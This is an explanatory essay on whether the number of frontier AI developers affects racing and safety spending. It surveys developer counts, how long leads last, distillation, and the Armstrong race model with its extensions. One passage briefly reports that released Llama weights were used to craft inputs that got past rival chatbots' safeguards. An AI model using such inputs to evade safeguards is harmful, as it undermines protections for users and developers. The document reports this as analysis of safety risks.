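# The number of frontier AI developers and its effect on racing and safety investment

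## What frontier developers are and why their number might matter

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are examples, and the group is small enough that one merger or newcomer would noticeably change its size. Researchers have debated for more than a decade whether that size matters for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered an early model in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. A larger group might lead each developer to take less care. It might also raise the chance of a catastrophe even if each developer is as careful as before, because there are more developers who could cause one.

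Which developers count as frontier depends on the definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, instead uses performance. Its *Our mission* defines frontier AI as the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art, so the models that qualify change as the field advances.

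These definitions can give different counts. A firm that uses 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model is a frontier developer under the Californian act. Cheaper chips will let more firms cross that line, but the number of firms with state-of-the-art models need not grow. The performance definition fits questions about racing better, because a developer hurries when rivals might overtake it, however much compute those rivals used. The wider group may also be relevant to questions about accidents. The California Legislature wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

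"Catastrophe" also covers a range. California's threshold is a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of competing AI companies, deals with a catastrophic failure or loss of control that wipes out every company's stake at once. Race models mostly concern events on Gan's scale.

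### Races in which care costs speed

Safety effort is the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives examples such as testing systems during development, studying their likely social effects before release, delaying a release until the evidence is good enough, and sometimes abandoning a project. Chips running safety experiments cannot train a stronger model or serve customers at the same time. Gan models this division of computing power, assuming that 5 per cent goes to safety research and half to capability research. Some safety work pays for itself because customers want products that behave well, so safety conflicts with speed only partly. The argument of Askell and colleagues requires only that resources devoted to safety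 add less to speed than the same resources would elsewhere.

Askell and colleagues define a race as a contest to develop a technology in which the first to succeed gets the largest reward. It may have no finish line, since companies may keep racing indefinitely to stay ahead of one another. A developer's lead is how far in time its best system is ahead of the next developer's. How much first place is worth in AI is uncertain. A company that enters later can build on the front-runner's research, learn more about the market and wait for regulators to decide on the rules. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may offer no first-mover advantage, but they analyze the more pessimistic case in which it offers at least a moderate one.

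Newspapers that chase the same story run a small race of this kind. An editor with a tip can publish now or spend two hours finding another witness. Many readers go to the paper that publishes first, so waiting may lose many readers if a rival has the same tip, but few if nobody else will hear of it until next week. Suppose two papers both publish unchecked, and neither would gain by being the only one to check. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Both editors may wish that both papers checked, but the first to start checking would lose the story to the other.

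If the story is false, the person it accuses suffers most, and that person may have bought neither paper. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault in more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles, recalled in 2018, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. One AI developer's actions can also affect other developers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives an example in which Meta released its Llama model with its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Programmers used the weights to construct inputs that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which are products of three other companies.

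A public good is something everyone can use without using it up, whether or not they paid for it. A published method for detecting when an AI system is deceiving its operators would be one. Each developer has some reason to free-ride, which means letting the others pay for such work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a related pattern in a model where one company supplies an AI system and other firms build products on it. When the supplier invests more in safety, the other firms invest less, though the total does not fall.

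### How the number could act on safety

The usual argument that fewer developers would be safer is that each would be under less pressure to hurry, leads would be longer, there would be fewer separate chances of an accident, and agreement would be easier. The number of developers could also affect safety through how safety staff and findings are spread, which can be a reason to want either fewer developers or more. Competition has some effects that favour a larger group.

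Gan describes two mechanisms that push companies to hurry. First, a catastrophe in the model destroys every company's stake, but each company considers only its own loss when choosing its speed. Second, the companies compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to early arrivals, and each added company is another rival from whom a head start can win the prize. Both mechanisms make companies hurry more as their number grows, provided that the total danger at a given common speed does not depend on how many companies there are.

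Competition can also reward safety, because customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will move to the safer firm if they have a choice. Askell and colleagues note that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though still some. The strength of this effect in AI depends on what buyers know, and few can judge the safety of a large neural network for themselves.

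More developers tend to mean shorter leads, partly for statistical reasons. If each developer's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range, the average gap between the best and the second best is a third of the range with two developers and a sixth with five. A developer with a long lead can stop for three months of testing and still finish first. But having fewer developers can also shorten the lead, because if those in second and third place merge, they may become a stronger competitor.

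A race might even slow down if rivals follow closely enough behind the leader. A fast follower is a developer that matches the leader's capability soon afterward and at lower cost, and being first is worth less when there are many of them. Gan models the extreme case, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Real releases are delayed and leave out private research, so this is a theoretical benchmark that nothing in the industry currently matches.

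Each developer is also a separate possible source of catastrophe. Modellers often express the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may occur given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month gives a probability of about 11 per cent over a year. If each of three developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14 per cent. With six developers, it would be about 26 per cent.

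That calculation suggests that fewer developers would be safer, but it assumes that each developer's danger stays the same as the number changes. One merged company might run as many risky experiments as the three it replaced, so the merger might do little to reduce risk. Gan analyses both possibilities. When each company carries a fixed danger of its own, each may take more care and slow down as a fourth and fifth join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Those cases include at most five companies and use illustrative numbers.

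Agreement among developers gets harder as their number grows. Three developers form three pairs in which trust can fail, while six form fifteen, and a single holdout may be enough to undo a limit that binds all of them at once. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* also reports that some AI safety researchers think a small number of developers is easier to monitor. But even with only two firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find conditions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* under which both race forever. A group small enough to agree on safety standards could also agree on prices, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

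It is less clear whether having few or many developers makes better use of safety staff and findings. People who know how to test and control advanced AI systems can work for only one employer at a time. If there are few developers, these people form larger teams, duplicate less work and are more likely to work at the developer with the most capable system. If there are many, they can try different methods and check one another's claims, though some teams may be too small to do much. Findings are easier to share than staff. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Effective sharing makes it less important how many employers the safety staff are divided among.

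### Number, closeness and care

The gaps between developers and their attitudes toward each other matter as well as their number. Eight developers, one of them two years ahead, may race less than three who release within weeks of each other. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, because a company then gains more by breaking an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues define enmity as how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely instead of the team itself, and in their model low enough enmity can make five teams more careful than two.

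Developers also differ in how careful they are, and strengthening the more careful one may not always help. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitor often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. A policy that removes one developer and gives its staff or chips to another therefore changes the relative strength of the remaining developers as well as their number.

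The companies in Gan's model, by contrast, are identical, and each newcomer brings a full supply of its own computing power. A real newcomer may be smaller, or less cautious, or consist largely of people who left an existing developer. Consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of separate frontier projects through merger, exit, law or a joint project, also takes different forms. A merger pools staff and chips, while an exit may scatter them. The race can also affect the number of developers. A bigger commercial prize attracts entrants and makes everyone hurry, so finding an industry both crowded and hasty is weak evidence that the crowding caused the haste.

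Nobody has observed the same AI industry with two different numbers of developers, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has a different weakness. The conclusions of formal models depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Gan's main case, for example, starts from a scenario in which unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on judgement. Calculations of combined risk require a number for the danger each developer poses, which nobody has measured. Theories of cooperation describe the general conditions under which agreements hold, but do not establish whether AI companies meet them.

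Experiments can change one condition at a time, but so far they have not always varied the number of competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put exactly two participants in every race and varied the private cost of taking risks, so it provides evidence on how people respond to a rival but not on the effect of adding a third participant. Other industries have had many firms at some times and few at others, but under different laws. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already penalize failures, and those pressures are weaker in AI.

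Arguments for merging projects, or for limiting their number by law, rely on all of this evidence and on a good deal of judgement. The developers' own conduct bears most directly on the question, but it is hard to interpret because outsiders can see releases and public statements far more easily than safety spending. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up, and leaders of rival companies voiced support. Nobody can tell from that episode whether a smaller group of developers would have made the call sooner or seen no need for it.

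## How many developers are at the frontier and how long a lead lasts

In late 2026, the number of frontier developers ranges from two to sixteen, depending on how they are counted. Capability indexes give the shortest lists and joint commitments give the longest. Some firms near the top of one list are missing from another.

### Counting by capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 fixed at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 points equals roughly three months of progress.

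A strict count puts two developers at the frontier, and a slightly looser one puts three. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on the index. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places these two models at the top of the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is about seven months behind Fable 5.2 at the average pace of improvement, but Google has since released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scores 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Carbon is third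 with 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

The number of frontier developers grows quickly as the window widens. The scores below come from data Epoch AI published in May 2026, and the last column is each developer's gap divided by the average pace of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
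| Google (US) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.1 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 11.0 |

Three developers were within three months of the best score, four within four months, and nine within a year. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, Epoch AI's margin of error for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 164, which includes the leader's score.

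According to Epoch AI, every model to hold the record since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Most of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also names Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax, which are not in the table. In July 2026, open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and these three companies held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there partly reflects low prices, so it is weak evidence that a developer is near the frontier.

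### Counting by computing power, law and signature

Counting frontier developers by training compute is harder because the developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose it. Epoch AI has no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Its speculative estimates for earlier ones are about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and about 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, though GPT-5 scored higher. These estimates put xAI well over California's threshold of 10^26 operations. GPT-5 alone would not put OpenAI over it, but OpenAI may have trained larger models. Chinese developers appear to be well below it, with estimates of 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5.8 × 10^24, about a seventeenth of the threshold, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

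The heavier duties in California's act apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold. The threshold excludes few of the leading American firms. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by August 2026. The Californian rule counts affiliates' revenue, so Google and Meta qualify on advertising alone, and xAI probably qualifies with the help of the social network X. The legal count is therefore probably five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft would join them if either has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Alibaba and Tencent easily earn enough, so their coverage depends on training compute. A smaller specialist such as MiniMax would have to reach the threshold on AI revenue alone.

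Counting the developers that have signed safety agreements gives a different list. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covered its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including xAI and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Samsung and IBM also signed, though they are not usually in contention for the best model, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a newer voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. Developers close enough to put pressure on the leaders can therefore be outside the agreements meant to reduce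 that pressure.

### How fast leads erode

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's mid-2026 article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 has held the top place longest since then, for just over three months.

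A model typically holds the record for seven weeks, but a company can lead for longer by releasing a new model that beats its own record. Epoch AI's record list shows OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, o1 in December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. OpenAI thus led for about six and a half months with two models. Google then led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 retook first place.

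Some changes in the lead may also be noise. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 per cent. The leader can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. All these rankings cover models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a stronger one it has not released.

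Open-weight developers are further back. According to Epoch AI, their best models trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The 2026 gap in score averaged 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because the top score rises in jumps. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a mark Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, but three days after Moonshot's release OpenAI set a record almost 8 points higher.

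Cyber tests give similar or longer lags. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude models that were four months old. On the network attacks, it matched Claude models that were nearly seven months old. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American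 models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, from 16 October 2026. It puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's own cyber index. That is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened since July.

Public benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. If the whole correction were right, a measured lag of four months would actually be closer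 to eight.

### How followers catch up

A rival's release first shows a follower that something is possible. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had reasoning models, some of them trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an older example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release.

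The follower then has to work out how the leader did it. It can learn part of the method from papers and technical reports and more from conversations between researchers, and researchers who change employers bring knowledge of what worked and what failed. This knowledge moves in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, but high salaries also draw people to the leaders. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also read the follower's papers and, if its models are open, study the models themselves.

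More efficient algorithms let a follower do the same training with fewer chips. DeepSeek, which had far less compute than OpenAI, developed methods that cut the cost of training and running its models. Epoch AI estimates that its reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to look for such savings, and a failed experiment wastes less compute on a small training run. But the largest developers also find efficient methods, and some methods bring larger gains at their scale.

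Finally, a follower can send a stronger rival model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, a practice the industry loosely calls distillation. This requires only a modest amount of data and no access to the rival's parameters. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the practice, and that American AI companies want Washington to regulate it.

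Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while a copy of nearly the same size got 62 per cent and one with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters got 34 per cent. The follower usually still needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow but not close a tenfold gap.

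Even a follower that knows exactly how the leader trained its model needs time to train its own. If a training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The leader can hold followers back further by restricting access to its model. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic restricts access because the model has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but this also leaves rivals with fewer outputs to train on.

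### What keeps the number small

Copying brings many developers to within a year of the frontier, but very few reach it, mainly because of the cost of compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run. MiniMax and Z.ai do the same, so they still pay to find out what works despite copying.

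The price of entry is also rising. Leading developers will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a newcomer has to plan for where the frontier will be in two or three years. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, where American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. Chinese developers can rent capacity abroad or use smuggled chips, and domestic production may catch up in the longer run. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

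Compute alone is not enough, as Grok 4's score relative to GPT-5's suggests. Acquisitions and laws can also change the number of developers. But a firm is unlikely to become a new competitor for first place without tens of billions of dollars or a backer who has them. The leaders may also gain an advantage from running more and better AI systems on their own research. Epoch AI considers this effect noticeable at most so far but expects it to grow.

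### A lead as a budget of time

A lead can be treated as the time a developer can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. Suppose developer A finishes training a model on 1 March and its nearest rival, B, will finish an equally capable one on 1 June, which gives A a three-month lead. If A tests its model for four months and B releases as soon as training ends, A releases on 1 July, a month after B.

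The outcome also depends on how long B tests. If B tests for two months, it releases on 1 August, and A still releases a month earlier after testing for four months. A loses first place only if it tests for over three months longer than B. If both test for four months, they release in the same order as if neither had tested, so the leader loses less of its lead under a common testing rule than by testing alone.

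If developer A has a seven-week lead, the median tenure on Epoch AI's index, and spends four months testing while a rival does none, A would end up about ten weeks behind. More developers would tend to shorten A's lead further. A can save some time by testing during training, and can work on its next model while testing the current one, though staff and chips limit how much of both it can do.

The effect of a delay also depends on the rival. B does its own research and gains on A every day that A waits. A follower that depends on A's published methods and outputs cannot start copying until A releases, so A's four months of testing may delay that follower by nearly four months. The follower's delay also helps defenders. AISI treats the open-weight lag as time for people who protect computer networks to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without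 the same safeguards.

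## The first race model and what it says about extra teams

A developer with a lead has time for safety work but may choose not to use it, because taking care lets rivals catch up. Armstrong and colleagues built a race model that works out how much care each team takes when it reasons this way, for any number of teams. They published it as an eight-page technical report in 2013 and in *AI and Society* in 2016. Economists writing in 2026 still take it as a starting point.

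### How the race works

The race has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

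μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. If μ is 5, capabilities are spread over five points, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. In every version they solve, the most capable team wins, just as it would if all the teams were fully safe, so cutting corners adds danger without changing the winner. Teams cut corners anyway because a team that took full care alone might lose.

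### Nobody knows who is ahead

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

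s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if μ is larger than en. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. Each extra team makes any one team less likely to win, so a team has less to lose by being a reckless winner, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same size relative to s. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as careful as two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

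### Each team knows only its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win even if it is careful, so it can afford precautions. A weak team has a reason to gamble. The same balancing of gain and cost applies, except that stronger rivals also take more care. This squeezes the teams' scores together, so a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals. If safety is a fixed fraction k of capability, the balance is ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and therefore

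s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses s = 0.8 against one rival and s = 0.4 against four. It becomes fully safe at a capability of 1.5 against one rival, but only at 3 against four.

A team of given capability thus never takes more care when it has more rivals, but the total risk can still fall as teams are added. At e = 0.5 and μ = 3, the chance of disaster is 16.7 per cent with five teams and 8.3 per cent with two. At μ = 5, it is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3.0 per cent with two.

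The reversal happens because the winner is the strongest team and takes risks only if its capability is below the fully safe level, so there is risk only when every team is below that level. The level is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. At μ = 5, each of two teams has a 30 per cent chance of being below its level, and the chance that both are is 9 per cent. Each of five teams has a 60 per cent chance, but the chance that all five are below is only about 8 per cent. When all the teams are below the level, the best of five is also likely to be proportionally closer to it than the best of two, so the winner's average risk is one in six with five teams and one in three with two. The overall risk is therefore about 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3.0 per cent with two. At μ = 3, by contrast, none of the five teams can be above 3, so the winner always takes some risk.

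For an enmity of e = 0.5, the two curves cross at about μ = 3.8, where the risk is about 5 per cent. With full enmity they cross at about 7.3, and with an enmity of 0.1 at about 1.2, where the risk is still 26 per cent. So extra teams reduce the risk over a wider range of μ when the teams are on better terms. The abstract mentions only that extra teams can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting teams up, except in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. They consider mergers the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

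### Everyone can see the gap

If every capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. The leader chooses

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. Take e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, which gives the leader a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth about 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and would do so, since letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3.

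Leads tend to shrink as teams join, and in this model a smaller lead means less safety. The capabilities of n teams are n random points that divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 pieces with the same average length. The lead is the piece between the top two points, so its average length is μ/(n + 1).

The table gives the probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas.

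| What teams know | Number of teams | μ = 1 | μ = 3 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 5 | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 2 | 55.6% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Own capability | 5 | 72.2% | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| All capabilities | 2 | 41.7% | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| All capabilities | 5 | 67.2% | 33.5% | 21.9% |

Ignorance is safest in every case. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm. Public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge when μ is large, because a close second team is enough to make the leader hurry, while under private knowledge the leader hurries only if every team is weak. When μ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the first column.

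Frontier AI in 2026 probably lies between the private and public cases, because developers can test their rivals' released models but not the ones still in training. The closer the industry is to the public case, the less the reversal matters, because extra teams never reduce the risk when capabilities are public. Nobody has measured μ or e for AI companies, so the percentages show the direction in which risk changes but don't estimate its actual level. According to the abstract of the 2016 journal version, the results would be a guide to safer development only if they held in more realistic models.

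### Luck

In the original model the highest score always wins, but in research a weaker laboratory sometimes finds the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

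where m is "decisiveness". A state that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the public-information results become those of the original model.

When states know nothing about capabilities, or only their own, higher decisiveness always increases risk, unless the risk is zero. A state has little reason to cut corners if the outcome depends mostly on luck. With high enmity and high decisiveness, public information is riskier than private, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck matters more, public information is safer, because two evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities gain less by undercutting and quickly become more careful. The curse of information therefore depends on capability reliably leading to victory, which Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest is more likely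 when a technology is an iteration of an existing one.

They illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of a close and public contest is the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme priority again, and a satellite was in orbit four months later. These examples are evidence that states hurry when they believe a rival is ahead, but they are weaker evidence about accidents, since building more missiles is different from building them carelessly.

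The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's carelessness can cause one too, both states take less care, because each state's precautions slow only itself, while their benefit depends partly on the other state.

### One choice, equal enmity and identical mergers

Each team in the original model chooses its safety level once, but real developers can change course, for example if their leaders come to believe that the next training run is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that teams in a one-shot race can't watch a rival and respond. In their own model, two firms advance their technology and each chooses when to stop, and pushing the frontier further increases the danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the firm that stops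 first knows the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Information helps here because seeing that a rival has stopped is a reason to stop, whereas in the original model it does harm because firms see that a rival is close and have a reason to hurry. But when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

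Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model also simplifies by assuming equal enmity between all teams. Two American companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to a Chinese one, and a single e cannot represent this. Enmity can also change the effect of a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead always makes the winner more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this second model a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

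The model also treats mergers crudely. Going from five teams to four removes one random draw and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a real merger pools staff and chips and can change the gap between the leading teams. The formulas give the effect of having fewer equally placed teams, so they fit a team dropping out better than two teams merging.

### Sharing the prize

A winner-take-all prize makes losing costly. A windfall clause is a pledge by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add one to the original model. The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize. How much the companies dislike the donation compared with keeping the money is the "donation enmity", d, on the same scale as enmity, so d = 0.4 means that a donation is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The pledge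 leaves the structure of the race alone and multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If e = 0.5, d = 0.4 and the companies pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to about 0.31. With two companies, public capabilities and μ = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 22.9 per cent to 14.8 per cent. If they pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero and the winner is fully safe.

In this example, two companies would gain from pledging everything as long as d is below about 0.42. With five companies the limit rises to about 0.67, which is higher than their enmity toward each other, so they would accept donations to a cause they like less than a rival's victory. They would do this because the race without a pledge is so dangerous that they expect little from it. Adding teams therefore makes the race worse but also makes each team more willing to pledge. Bova and colleagues warn against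 deliberately making the race more dangerous to get companies to sign.

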